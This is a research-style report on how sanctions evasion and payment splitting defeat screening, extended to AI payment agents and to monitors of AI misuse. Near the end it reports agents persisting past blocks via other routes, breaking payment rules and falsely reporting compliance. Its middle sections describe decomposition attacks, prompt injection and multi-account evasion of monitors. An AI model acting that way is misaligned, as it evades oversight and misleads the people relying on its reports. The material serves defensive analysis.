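The sub-agents mostly pay suppliers, so they are a direct risk for an AI agent that sells goods or collects payment on invoices. An AI agent that buys goods faces the reverse risk, that an unlisted company will sell it a blocked party's goods and pass the money back to that party. Name matching fails in both cases because the intermediary is not on any list.

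#### How much money A7 moves

A7 claimed in January 2026 to process more than 2,000 transactions a day and to have handled 7.5 trillion rubles, or $91.5 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions A7 Network, a Russian-Tied Shadow Banking Web Used by Iran* (2026). A7 sells sanctions evasion, so it has reason to exaggerate. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, found that the sub-agents had processed more than $17 billion between January 2025 and June 2026, less than a fifth of A7's figure, though the periods differ and investigators may have missed some sub-agents.

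The network has also replaced its intermediaries as authorities found them. The National Crime Agency cites an estimate that about $8 billion had flowed through a single Kyrgyz trading company by April 2025. That company went into liquidation in February 2026. By August 2025, 78 percent of A7's transactions were already going through Chinese jurisdictions, and A7 has since opened offices in Nigeria and Zimbabwe. In Nigeria it worked with a payment firm connected to British, Spanish and Ugandan financial companies, adding another business between the sub-agent and the bank.

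#### What the authorities did about it

OFAC listed several A7 companies in August 2025, including A7 LLC. From that day, a bank screening against the current list could catch a payment to A7 LLC, but not one from a sub-agent with another name. If A7 LLC owned at least half of a sub-agent, the US 50 percent rule would have blocked the sub-agent too, but the bank would have had to discover the ownership. If A7 LLC controlled the sub-agent but owned less than half of it, the rule would not have applied.

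On October 1, 2026, OFAC sanctioned the whole network as a significant transnational criminal organization. The same day, FinCEN proposed to prohibit fund transfers involving the sub-agents under the Combating Russian Money Laundering Act. The proposal covers more than Russian business because, as Newsroom America reports, Iran's central bank and Revolutionary Guard Corps, as well as ransomware criminals, used the same sub-agents. The public has 30 days to comment after the proposal's official publication.

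A ban based on a company's role in the network doesn't depend on who owns the company. But a bank can obey the ban only if it can recognize sub-agents, and new ones are cheap to set up. FinCEN therefore also issued an alert to help banks detect them. *UK NCA issues industry-wide alert on A7 Russia sanctions evasion network* (O'Kane, 2026) reports that Britain had published its own alert a month earlier, which the UK Treasury called its first industry-wide one.

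FinCEN has also tried to deal with renamed firms in the case of Huione Group, a Cambodian financial conglomerate. Its 2025 measures against Huione applied to a defined set of companies. FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group* (2026) proposes adding H-Pay Service PLC and any "successor entity" to that set. FinCEN would no longer have to name each new company before the ban applied, but each bank would have to work out for itself whether a company it had never heard of was Huione's successor.

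### When the intermediary is a bank

Iran's "shadow banking" uses exchange houses and front companies abroad to receive and spend money for sanctioned people and companies. FinCEN searched suspicious activity reports from US financial institutions and found about $14.7 billion in potentially related transactions between January 2025 and August 2026. Newsroom America's *Treasury's FinCEN Flags Nearly $15 Billion in Potential Iranian Shadow Banking* (2026) lists the most common routes: $2.6 billion went from banks in mainland China to banks in the United Arab Emirates, $981 million from Singapore to the UAE, and $922 million from the UK to the UAE.

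None of these routes starts or ends in Iran, so a rule blocking payments to Iranian banks would not have caught them. A rule blocking every payment from China to the UAE would mostly stop lawful trade. The total may be too high or too low, because it includes payments that only looked suspicious and excludes any that no bank reported.

On November 23, 2026, the U.S. Treasury sanctioned more than two dozen exchange houses, front companies and key people in Iran's shadow banking networks, according to its *Operation Economic Outcast Disrupts Iran's Global Shadow Banking Networks*. Until that day, a search of the sanctions list for any of these companies by name would have found nothing.

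FinCEN can also act against a foreign bank that carries such payments by barring US banks from keeping correspondent accounts for it, which cuts it off from dollar payments through the United States. Orrick (2026) describes one such proposal, which would apply to a bank's operations in the UAE but not to its operations in Egypt or its branches elsewhere. A supplier's access to dollars could therefore depend on which operation holds its account, so a screen would need to check the branch as well as the bank's name.

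Treasury guidance from October 2026 alerted companies to this risk, which PYMNTS interprets as a liquidity problem as much as a legal one. Even with an approved distributor and a valid invoice, the Ohio shop could have a payment that never arrives.

The payer may not know which intermediary banks will carry a transfer. Banks don't always see the whole chain either, because a foreign correspondent may let other institutions use its account. PYMNTS's *How Better Payment Details Help Banks Screen Crypto Exposure* (2026) reports that federal examiners have described how US banks can detect this. An AI agent can screen the bank that its seller names, but it has to rely on its own bank to screen the rest of the route. Bank of America's routing directory showed that this reliance can be misplaced.

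### GVA Capital and the investor everyone knew about

Executives at GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, had met the blocked person behind their client, so they did not need better data to identify him. In 2016, the firm sought money from Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian billionaire, for a US technology company, and its managers visited him in France. He then invested through a chain of entities, and the firm dealt with his nephew, Nariman Gadzhiev.

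OFAC put Kerimov on the SDN List in April 2018. GVA Capital kept managing his investment, originally about $20 million, until 2021 and took instructions from his nephew, whom it knew to be Kerimov's proxy. In June 2025, OFAC fined the firm $215,988,868, the legal maximum, for these violations and for failing to respond properly to a subpoena.

Screening the nephew and the investing entities against the SDN List in 2018 would have raised no alert. A list of formal owners would not have established Kerimov's interest either, because it ran through a trust and offshore companies. The best evidence of that interest was what the firm's own staff remembered and what was in their correspondence. OFAC criticized the firm for relying on formal ownership when it knew whose money it was handling.

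An AI agent that pays invoices may never see such evidence. The Ohio shop's owner might remember from a trade fair that the distributor's "new" managing director works for a blocked businessman, but an agent with only a seller's name and a sanctions list has no way to detect the connection. Giving the agent access to the company's email and supplier notes could help if someone wrote the fact down. Asking staff what they know about a seller before the first payment would also help. Neither measure would have stopped GVA Capital, because its managers knew the facts and went ahead.

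### How easily someone can buy a shell company

Anyone who wants a company without their own name on it can try to buy one from a corporate service provider, a business that registers companies for clients. International standards require these providers to identify the real owner. In *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether they do, using a field experiment in which they posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially.

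Researchers sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 providers in 182 countries, randomly varying the customer described. Some emails appeared to come from a low-risk customer. Others suggested a link to terrorist financing or a risk of corruption, such as a consultant for government contracts from a country known for bribery. The researchers then recorded whether each provider replied and which identity documents it demanded.

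Of the providers' replies, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all. The researchers calculated that an ordinary customer would have to approach about 12 providers, on average, to get an offer of an untraceable company. The figure was about 8 in rich countries and 25 in tax havens, so providers in the places with the worst reputations followed the rules best. Even the customer with apparent terrorist links would have to approach only about 17.

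Writing twelve emails takes an afternoon, and language models have since made it even easier. This is a serious problem for any check that assumes fronts are hard to create. But the experiment is more than a decade old, and many countries have tightened their rules since. The researchers also stopped before buying most of the companies, so some providers might have asked for documents later. A provider that didn't answer may have been refusing a suspicious customer or just ignoring an unsolicited email.

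A shell company is much less useful without a bank account. In *Banking Bad?*, the same researchers registered real companies with different levels of apparent risk and emailed banks around the world to ask about opening accounts. Under international rules, banks should be more careful with riskier customers, but their responses varied little with the risk. An account in the company's own name is therefore only limited evidence that a bank has checked its owners.

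### Why names don't reveal ownership

Companies in the same group often have unrelated names even when nobody is hiding anything. Gupta's benchmark of US federal contractors contains 13,716 links between a company and its ultimate parent, and in 3,222 of them, nearly a quarter, the two names share no distinctive word. Aerojet Rocketdyne, for instance, belongs to L3Harris Technologies.

Five methods of comparing names, from exact matching to embeddings, had to decide whether two given names were linked. All but one found every test link between identical names. The best method found 64 percent of the links between names that differed but shared a distinctive word, but no method found more than 4.7 percent of the links between names that shared no distinctive word. The test supplied both names, whereas the earlier results on finding candidates showed that a real search would almost never have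 paired names with no distinctive word in common.

Addresses were little help in linking subsidiaries to their parent companies, because parents often don't trade themselves. Only 608 of the 10,307 parents, or 5.9 percent, had received a federal contract, and the data had no address for the rest. In the 130 cases where both companies had an address and their names had nothing in common, the addresses matched 10 percent of the time.

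Gupta took 794 of the links in which the parent's and subsidiary's names share no word and checked them against the subsidiary lists that US-listed companies file with the securities regulator. The filings confirmed 64 percent of the links, compared with 0.16 percent when the same companies were checked against a randomly chosen parent's filing. An agent that needs to know who owns a supplier should therefore look up filings rather than try to improve its name matching.

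Official records of a company's parent can also conflict. Gupta compared the parents recorded for 248 companies in two government sources, both of which draw on the companies' registrations, and found substantively different parents in 18.5 percent of cases. One record wrongly listed a removals company as the parent of 103 waste-management businesses. A rule that removed such errors by looking for mismatched names also removed genuine corporate groups, including Berkshire Hathaway.

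These companies had disclosed their parents under penalty of law. A blocked person who sets up a front can choose a name with no connection to anything listed and file no subsidiary list, so the results for evasion should be worse. The benchmark did not test whether language models can identify a company's owner from their training data. A model may well be able to identify L3Harris as the owner of Aerojet Rocketdyne, but its training data can't include a front company formed after its training ended.

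### What evidence can expose an intermediary

#### Ownership registers

A register of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company, is the most direct evidence where it exists and is open. The UK's is free to search, but it lists only people who have more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, or some other form of control. If two blocked persons own exactly 25 percent each, OFAC's rule blocks the company, but neither stake is large enough to put its owner on the register. The same is true of five blocked persons with 10 percent each.

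Many ownership registers are closed to the public. The EU's highest court ended general public access to European registers in 2022. The US database was never public, and in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to it. A final rule revising the reporting requirements took effect on August 14, 2026, according to NASCUS's *Treasury and FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters, and Summaries*.

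EconoTimes' *US Treasury proposes expanded customer checks for financial firms* (2026) reports that in November 2026 FinCEN proposed that financial institutions collect information to verify the owners of their business customers. This would help a US bank that has the front company as its customer, but it would not give the buyer anything to search. A register entry is also usually what the company declared, so if a blocked person's cousin or lawyer holds the shares on paper, the register shows the cousin or lawyer.

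#### Addresses

Apple could have identified SIS from its address because the listed company was still using it. Professional fronts use less revealing addresses. FinCEN's Iran analysis raised concerns about companies registered in the Marshall Islands and the British Virgin Islands, usually at addresses linked to corporate registries, Newsroom America reports. Thousands of lawful companies can share such an address. Treating a shared address as a match would flag all of them, but ignoring it would lose one of the few visible links between two fronts.

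#### Trade patterns

Most of the National Crime Agency's seven warning signs for A7 concern what a company does and how it presents itself. They include a company with little history that moves large sums, invoices for goods the supplier doesn't usually sell, transfers between obscure companies in unrelated industries, and a website with stock photos and no named staff. The agency warns that no single sign is enough.

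A bank can see patterns more easily than a single seller can. It may notice that a six-month-old textile trader has paid for machine tools, medical equipment and wheat, while the Ohio shop sees only the payment for its lathe. Patient operators can also make a front behave like an ordinary trader, and an honest new distributor may have a short history, few named staff and a poor website.

#### Wallet tracing

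Stablecoin transfers leave a public record, so tracing firms can follow money between addresses and identify the ones they recognize. But a newly created address has no history to follow. If an exchange pools its customers' money, the public trail ends at the exchange, and only its private records show who withdrew what.

Blocked parties can also move funds off the blockchain. FinCEN (2026) reports that the Revolutionary Guard Corps launders the proceeds of digital assets through networks of shell companies. The US Treasury has sanctioned eight currency dealers in Canada, and PYMNTS reports that many of them had done business with sanctioned Iranian crypto exchanges. Regulators had planned to attach identifying details to more cross-border payments, including crypto, but Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that FinCEN withdrew the proposal in November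 2026.

### What an agent could check within one purchase

Before the shop's agent orders a bearing from a new distributor, it can ask the distributor for its legal name, registration number, owners and bank details, and check the answers against outside records. The table lists what such checks could catch. Nobody has measured how often they work when an AI agent runs them.

| Check | What it could catch | What would get past it |
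|---|---|---|
| Look up the registration number in the seller's home country | A company that doesn't exist, or that someone formed last month | An older company bought for the purpose |
| Ask for every owner, screen them and add up the blocked stakes | A blocked owner whom the seller discloses | A false answer or an owner on paper only |
| Screen the directors, the address and the seller's bank | A listed director or bank behind an unlisted trading name | A front with no listed person on record |
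| Compare the seller's legal name with the holder of the bank account | Money going to a different company | A front with an account in its own name |
| Compare the invoice with the seller's usual products | A textile trader selling spindle bearings | A convincing website and a well-made false invoice |
| For stablecoins, check the address with a tracing service | A listed address, or one with known links to it | A new address, or money that passed through an exchange |

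The agent should ask for all owners, not only those above 25 percent, because small stakes held by blocked parties can together be large enough to block the company. It can then add up those stakes in code. The bank-account check depends on the country. Banks in the UK and the euro area can compare a payee's name with the account holder's before many payments, but the shop may not have this option for a transfer from Ohio.

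Most of these checks take seconds or minutes, and a language model is well suited to reading registry pages and invoices in other languages. Getting the owners' names is the step most likely to cause delay, because the seller has to supply them. The seller can easily give a false answer, as Swedbank Latvia's customer did when it denied any connection with Crimea. The answer is still useful if the agent can compare it with a register or with details the seller gave elsewhere.

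An agent that sees warning signs should usually ask a question instead of automatically refusing to trade. Suppose one new seller in 10,000 is a front for a blocked party, and a set of signs picks out 80 percent of fronts and 5 percent of honest sellers. Among 10,000 sellers, the agent would flag about 500 honest ones and, on average, less than one front. An honest distributor can often clear up the doubt with a registration document or a phone call.

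## Can a limit survive a user who splits payments or requests?

A limit on the size of each payment fails when someone splits a payment into smaller ones. A limit on the total works better, but only if whoever enforces it can tell which payments come from the same person or company. AI services have a similar problem when a user divides a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless. The service can assess the requests together only if it can link them. Checking identities is the surest way to link accounts, but it takes away some of users' privacy and keeps some of them out.

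### How US law treats splitting

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. To stop customers from avoiding a report by splitting a deposit, the rules treat multiple cash transactions as one if the bank knows they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. Two $6,000 deposits at different branches on Monday therefore require a report, but one on Monday and one on Tuesday do not.

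Other businesses have a similar duty. If a customer pays the Ohio machine shop more than $10,000 in cash for a used lathe, the shop must report it, and installments count toward the total. Payments within 24 hours of each other automatically count as related. Payments further apart count if the shop knows, or has reason to know, that they are connected.

Splitting cash transactions to avoid such a report is a separate crime called structuring, even if the money is legal. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a gambler who had used cash to buy cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each at several banks. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew structuring was illegal. Congress changed the law the same year, so prosecutors now have to prove only that the person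 knew about the reporting rule and meant to evade it.

Banks must also look for splitting that stays below the daily total. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), which settles a case against Bank of America, sets out the duty to report suspicious transactions that "involve or aggregate to at least $5,000", including those designed to evade the reporting rules. The duty isn't limited to cash or to a single day, so a customer who deposits $9,000 every morning could avoid every cash report and still be reported for suspicious activity.

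A run of small deposits can be innocent, though. For example, a shop whose insurance covers only $10,000 in cash has a good reason to deposit $9,000 at a time. In 2017, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of structuring cases in which the Internal Revenue Service had seized money, and found that the money came from a legal source in about nine out of ten.

These laws are little direct help to a company that uses an AI agent. Agents pay electronically, and the cash rules don't cover a purchasing manager who splits a $12,000 order to stay under the company's own approval limit, so the company has to enforce that limit itself.

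### Five payments of $9,000

Suppose the shop lets its agent make payments of up to $10,000 without approval, and the purchasing manager wants to send a distributor $45,000. The manager asks for five payments of $9,000, and all five pass.

The shop then adds a cap of $20,000 over any seven days. The first two payments total $18,000, and the software stops the third because it would bring the total to $27,000. But if the manager uses five accounts that the software treats as separate customers, each account pays $9,000 once and stays far below the cap.

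| Limit | Amount paid from one account | Amount paid from five unlinked accounts |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 per payment | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| Also $20,000 per account in any seven days | $18,000 | $45,000 |
| Also $20,000 per payee in any seven days | $18,000 | $18,000 |

The five accounts could send $90,000 a week rather than $45,000, because the account cap lets each one make two $9,000 payments. With enough accounts, the cap hardly limits the total.

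The cap in the last row works without linking the payers, because it adds up the money going to each payee. A deployer can do this easily when all the payments go through its own system, but a bank or platform that sees only some of them would calculate too low a total. The cap would also fail if the payee collected the money through several companies, unless someone linked those companies.

The way the software counts payments can also let a user get around the cap. If the cap resets every Monday instead of covering any seven-day period, the manager can send $18,000 on Sunday and another $18,000 on Monday. If the software counts only completed payments, five orders placed in the same second might all pass because the total is still zero when each one is checked. The software should therefore count a payment as soon as the agent orders it.

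Even a well-built weekly cap only slows a patient user. At two payments a week, the manager could send all $45,000 in just over two weeks, and $936,000 in a year. A second cap over a longer period would help, but every cap also blocks honest purchases. The shop might need three $9,000 spindles in one week, for example. Sending the third order to the owner for approval is better than refusing it, as long as the owner can also see the first two.

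Sanctions bans apply to payments of any amount, so sanctions checks should have no minimum. If the shop looked up a seller's owners only for orders above $5,000, the manager could avoid the check by splitting a large order into smaller ones. Checking each seller before its first payment, whatever the amount, removes that reason to split.

### What two large banks left unmonitored

Banks have far more data and staff to add up payments than a machine shop does, but two of the largest US penalties involved banks that left much of their activity unmonitored.

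TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiracy charges that included money laundering. According to the US Department of Justice's announcement, *TD Bank Pleads Guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and Money Laundering Conspiracy Violations in $1.8B Resolution* (2024), the bank chose to exclude most checks, all domestic Automated Clearing House transfers, and several other types of transaction from automated monitoring. These exclusions covered 92 percent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, from January 2018 to April 2024. Most of that money was presumably lawful, so the figure doesn't measure how much crime the bank missed.

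One laundering network moved more than $470 million through TD Bank, mainly by depositing cash in accounts held in other people's names. The deposits were often well above the $10,000 reporting threshold. Members of the network gave bank employees more than $57,000 in gift cards to keep them processing the transactions. The bank filed reports on the cash deposits, but employees left out the name of the person making them, so an investigator who searched the reports for that person could not have added up the deposits.

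TD Bank's settlements with US authorities totaled about $3 billion. FinCEN's share was $1.3 billion, its largest penalty against a bank, according to TRACE International's *A Treasury Enforcement Action Echoes the Administration’s Anti-Corruption Priorities*.

In October 2026, FinCEN imposed a $1.2 billion penalty on Bank of America, separate from the $11.7 million sanctions settlement over the bank's payment router. The $1.2 billion includes credit for a $750 million OCC penalty, so adding the two would overstate the total. The bank admitted to willfully violating the Bank Secrecy Act. In such cases "willfully" includes reckless disregard, so the admission doesn't mean that the bank intended to help criminals.

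Newsroom America's *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026) reports that the OCC found the bank's system had failed to properly monitor trillions of dollars in transactions. The bank also knew for years that it was not passing potentially suspicious activity on to its investigators, and it still had not corrected this more than a year after agreeing to a 2024 order to fix its program.

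The bank reported more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions late, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Penalizes Bank of America More Than $1.21 Billion* (2026). More than $1 billion of that total involved what the Treasury considers priority risks, such as Chinese money laundering networks. The full amount is probably higher, because the $5 billion covers only the transactions identified so far. FinCEN has ordered a lookback to find others.

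Akiva, in *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties*, reports the Treasury's finding that the bank relied heavily on police inquiries and warnings from other banks to find problems, instead of its own systems. It was also slow to respond to concerns about customers who received money from unknown third parties. A bank that looks at each such payment separately may see nothing odd. It has to look at the payments together to notice that many strangers are paying the same customer.

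The OCC also penalized the bank for sending wires with inaccurate sender names, according to *OCC Fines Bank of America $750M and American Express $350M* (2026). The next bank to handle the wire uses the sender's name both to screen the payment and to total that sender's payments, so a wrong name can cause a missed sanctions match and make one sender look like two.

Bank of America had software that grouped related alerts and gave each group a risk score, according to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine*. Merrill relied on this system from 2020 to 2024, and the Securities and Exchange Commission later fined it over suspicious activity reports it had failed to file. Scoring groups is a sensible defense against splitting, because ten minor alerts may matter more together than separately. But the score depends on which alerts the software puts in the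 group. If it divides one customer's alerts among three groups, each group may look minor.

In a smaller case similar to TD Bank's, FinCEN fined a US broker-dealer $125 million, partly for failing to monitor more than 50,000 foreign-currency wires worth over $10 billion, according to the law firm Troutman. A 2018 order had already identified faults in the broker-dealer's monitoring. The wires averaged about $200,000, so nobody had to split them to avoid detection.

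These cases are therefore weak evidence about how well monitoring detects careful splitting. They mostly show that large banks can leave whole categories of payments unmonitored, or alerts unread, for years. A company that gives its agent a card, a bank account and a stablecoin wallet could easily make TD Bank's mistake by applying its weekly cap to only one of the three.

### Requests that look harmless one at a time

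AI companies train their models to refuse some tasks and often add a monitor, a second program that reads the conversation and flags anything harmful. If the monitor judges each request separately, a user may be able to get a forbidden task done in pieces. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. It is similar to structuring, except that payments can simply be added up, while a monitor has to judge whether several harmless-looking requests are harmful together.

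*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests how well monitors detect this. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. Some contain decomposition attacks by the user, and others contain prompt injections, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or other text that the agent reads. For comparison, it also includes harmless transcripts and ones in which the agent refused the harmful task.

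The harmful tasks in the decomposition transcripts had between three and thirteen parts, with a median of seven. A harder version placed harmless requests between some of the parts, so the monitor could not rely on suspicious steps being consecutive.

#### How many attacks the monitors catch

The benchmark's main measure is the share of attacks a monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10 percent of harmless transcripts. Capping the false-alarm rate makes the comparison fair, because a monitor that flagged everything would catch every attack.

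Pramod and colleagues summarize a monitor's performance across all possible settings with a number called AUC. It is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect monitor scores 1 and a coin flip scores 0.5. The catch-rate ranges in the table are calculated rather than measured, and show the lowest and highest rates that each AUC allows at a false-alarm rate of 10 percent.

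| What the monitor judges | Type of attack | AUC | Possible catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's actions | Decomposition | 0.95 | 50% to 100% |
| The agent's actions | Prompt injection | 0.99 | 90% to 100% |
| The content of the conversation | Prompt injection | 0.52 | 0% to 58% |

The lower bound on the catch rate for decomposition attacks follows from the definition of AUC, which is the average catch rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100 percent. If a monitor catches half the attacks at a 10 percent false-alarm rate, it can catch at most half at any lower rate and at most all of them at any higher rate, so its AUC is at most 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1, or 0.95. Even a monitor with an AUC of 0.95 could therefore miss up to half of the attacks at the 10 percent false-alarm rate the researchers chose.

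Monitors did much better against injections when they evaluated the agent's actions rather than the contents of the conversation. For a payment agent, this suggests watching the transfers it orders and their totals, as well as the messages it receives.

#### Catching an attack in time

A monitor can also flag an attack too late to stop it, or before there is real evidence of it. Pramod and colleagues therefore marked a "harm window" in each harmful transcript, from the agent's first harmful step to the point where it carries out the overall goal. The monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

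By this measure, every monitor did poorly on decomposition attacks, even though the median window was ten messages long, compared with two for injections. A payment flag raised after the fifth transfer may help an investigator, but it won't recover the money.

Showing a monitor more of the history may not be enough. Pramod and colleagues cite Hills and colleagues (2026), who studied an agent that spread a hidden task over several changes to a software project. Monitors given more history missed the task, and only one that tracked growing suspicion caught it. Keeping a running total of payments works in much the same way.

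#### Why real use is harder

A false-alarm rate of 10 percent would be far too high for most services. At that rate, a service that handles a million agent tasks a day would flag about 100,000 harmless ones. Because real attacks are rare, nearly every flag would be false, as with banks' sanctions alerts.

Google's Gemma 4 generated both the agents' replies and their simulated tool results in the decomposition transcripts, so real conversations may look different. The researchers also expect benchmark results to overstate safety because real attackers can invent attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain. Each attack in the benchmark takes place within a single conversation, so the monitor never has to identify which requests belong together.

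### What monitoring cannot do without linkage

A user can remove that advantage by using several accounts. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that if a service can't link an attacker's accounts, no monitor that relies on request history can both reliably stop split tasks and rarely block ordinary users.

Suppose three accounts each ask a different harmless question, and the three answers together would complete a forbidden task. The accounts might belong to three strangers, or to one person who will combine the answers elsewhere. The service's records are identical in both cases, so any monitor would treat them alike. Allowing all three requests may help an attacker, but blocking one may turn away a stranger who did nothing wrong.

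A smarter monitor would not solve this. Sun and colleagues assumed an ideal one with unlimited computing power, the complete history of requests and perfect information about what each answer could contribute to a forbidden task. Even that monitor could not determine who would combine the answers, because users combine them outside the service.

The service has an advantage if the ordinary users who ask such questions are mostly long-standing customers, because it can be stricter with new accounts. But if many ordinary users are new too, it would block them along with the attackers. The advantage also disappears when attackers can keep trying.

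Sun and colleagues tested ten monitoring policies on 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same kinds of help. They allowed a policy to block at most 1 percent of these harmless requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated ones. These limits are much stricter than the 10 percent in the Oxford benchmark, and probably closer to what paying customers would accept. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many ordinary users.

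A service can still defend against splitting by getting better evidence of who owns each account, making new accounts harder or more expensive to open, or controlling how people use the answers. It can also stop more attacks if it accepts blocking more ordinary users, which might be reasonable for a few very dangerous subjects.

Payments are easier to monitor than text requests in one respect, because money has to reach a payee and goods have to reach an address, while someone can combine text answers on a private computer. A purchasing platform can detect that five apparently unrelated accounts are paying the same new distributor or having parts delivered to the same warehouse. This doesn't prove that the accounts have one owner, since a popular distributor has many customers, but it gives the platform something to check that an AI service often lacks.

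### Anthropic's ownership rule and the accounts that got around it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to exclude customers based on who owns them. It doesn't offer Claude in some countries, including China, but companies from those countries could still sign up through subsidiaries elsewhere. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025), Anthropic extended the ban to organizations that companies from those countries control, wherever the organizations operate. This includes any organization that is more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by such companies.

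The rule is a company's own policy rather than a sanctions law. It resembles OFAC's 50 percent rule, although OFAC's also covers a stake of exactly half, and is just as hard to apply because a customer who expects a refusal has a reason to hide its owners.

Five months later, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that three excluded Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. According to Anthropic, they used the answers to train their own models. One reseller of access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed this traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

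That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest user could easily reach. Many of the individual requests also looked ordinary. So a limit on each account would have had to be very low to stop the companies, and it would have restricted ordinary customers first.

Anthropic did eventually link the accounts using internet addresses, technical details of the requests and information from other companies. It found signs such as shared payment methods and coordinated timing. This doesn't contradict the proof by Sun and colleagues, which applies to accounts that a service cannot link. Real attackers leave traces, especially when they run thousands of accounts. But Anthropic found these links after millions of exchanges, and someone who needs only five accounts would leave far fewer traces.

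The counts come only from Anthropic, which competes with the three companies and supports tighter controls on China's access to AI technology. Outsiders can't tell from the report how many accounts Anthropic missed or how many honest customers it suspected.

Anthropic responded by strengthening checks on the kinds of accounts the networks had exploited most often, such as those for education, security research and startups. These accounts exist to make access easier, so some of the burden falls on students and small companies.

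### What linkage costs

An identity check makes each new account harder to open. If opening an account takes only an email address, a user can have thousands. In 2025, OpenAI began asking organizations for a government-issued ID before giving them access to some of its models through its developer service. One ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. Someone who wanted five verified organizations at once would need five people willing to lend their IDs, which is possible but much harder than creating five email addresses.

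The same rule shuts out people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI accepted IDs only from countries it supported, and some people have no suitable document. Others, such as a journalist researching a violent group or a patient asking about an illness, have good reasons not to show one. Some people will stop asking questions if a service attaches their legal name to each one.

Collecting ID documents also creates a risk. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside customer-service provider may have exposed photos of the government IDs of about 70,000 users. Many of them had sent the photos to prove their age. A service that checks everyone's ID to stop a few attackers creates a valuable target for thieves, and most of the people harmed by a theft are honest users.

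*Personhood credentials* (2024), by Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, proposes digital credentials that let a person prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. An issuer would give each person only one, so a service could limit how many accounts that person opens without storing their passport. But the issuer still has to check identities, and people can sell or lend their credentials.

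Every identity check is vulnerable to paid stand-ins. A bank can verify a passport perfectly and still open an account for someone acting for another person. Front companies cause the same problem, and creating another one is often cheap. Identity checks therefore make splitting more expensive but not impossible, so they work better against casual users than against states and well-funded criminals.

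Whether linking payments or requests is worth the loss of privacy depends on what a service already knows. Banks must identify their customers anyway, so they learn little new by using those records to add up payments. The Ohio shop knows all its employees and can apply one weekly total to the whole company, whichever employee, agent or card makes the payment. The privacy argument against linkage is weak for limits like these.

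It is much stronger for a public AI service that answers everyday questions. Demanding a passport from hundreds of millions of users would certainly burden them heavily to stop a small number of attacks, and determined attackers could still find other people to show passports for them. It would be more proportionate for the service to require identification only for the most dangerous capabilities, or before an agent can move large sums, and leave ordinary use open. Attackers could still combine answers from the open part of the service. Sun and colleagues' result implies that the service has to accept some of that risk or block more honest users.

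## Can an agent be talked into a prohibited payment, or hide one on its own?

Users have talked AI agents into forbidden payments in simulated banks. Success rates range from a fraction of a percent to about half, depending on the model and on how hard the rules are to apply. Agents have also broken payment rules without being asked, usually after reading them, and some then reported that they had complied. But none of the studies below found an agent removing a sanctioned party's name on its own initiative to get a payment past a filter, something bank employees did for years.

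### Bank employees who edited payment messages

One way to defeat a sanctions filter is to change the text before the filter scans it. BNP Paribas, a French bank, pleaded guilty in 2014 to conspiring to violate US sanctions and agreed to pay about $8.97 billion. It admitted moving more than $8.8 billion through the US financial system for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients between 2004 and 2012. According to the US Justice Department's announcement, the bank removed references to sanctioned clients from payment messages and told other banks not to mention them. It also routed payments through third-party banks to hide its own role.

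BNP Paribas's incentive was profitable dollar business. The department quoted an internal message in which compliance staff called the commercial stakes "significant" and declined to block the business. The bank hid its clients' names from US banks and regulators, but the people who handled the accounts knew who the clients were. It reviewed its past dollar payments only after discussions with federal and Manhattan prosecutors.

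Standard Chartered, a British bank, settled similar charges in 2012. In payments sent between 2001 and 2007, its London office replaced Iranian banks' codes with its own, so the bank's New York branch received messages with no sign of Iran. Standard Chartered approached US authorities in 2010, after starting an internal review.

Prosecutors extended the 2012 agreement while they investigated whether violations had continued. In 2019, the bank agreed to pay about $1.1 billion to US and British authorities in a second round of settlements. It admitted that two employees in Dubai had helped customers with ties to Iran send about $240 million through the United States between 2007 and 2011. The customers used trading companies registered in the United Arab Emirates as fronts, so this time the payment messages could be accurate without revealing the real client.

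An AI agent that writes its own payment orders has similar opportunities, because it reads the seller's website and emails and then fills in the fields that the bank will screen. It earns no bonus, but a filter can stop it from finishing its task.

### Four causes of a forbidden payment

If the Ohio machine shop's agent broke the shop's rules by paying a blocked distributor, the agent's log of messages, tool calls and reports might show why, even if the bank's records did not.

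| Cause | What the log would show | Where researchers have observed it |
|---|---|---|
| Deception by the user | A false reason to pay, followed by the payment | Simulated payments |
| Ignorance of the rule, or failure to apply it | No rule, or an order that contradicts the rule | Mainly simulated trading |
| Persistence after a block | A refusal, followed by a payment through another route | Simulated payments and other office work |
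| Concealment | A report or record that doesn't match what the agent did | Mainly other office work, with at least one simulated payment |

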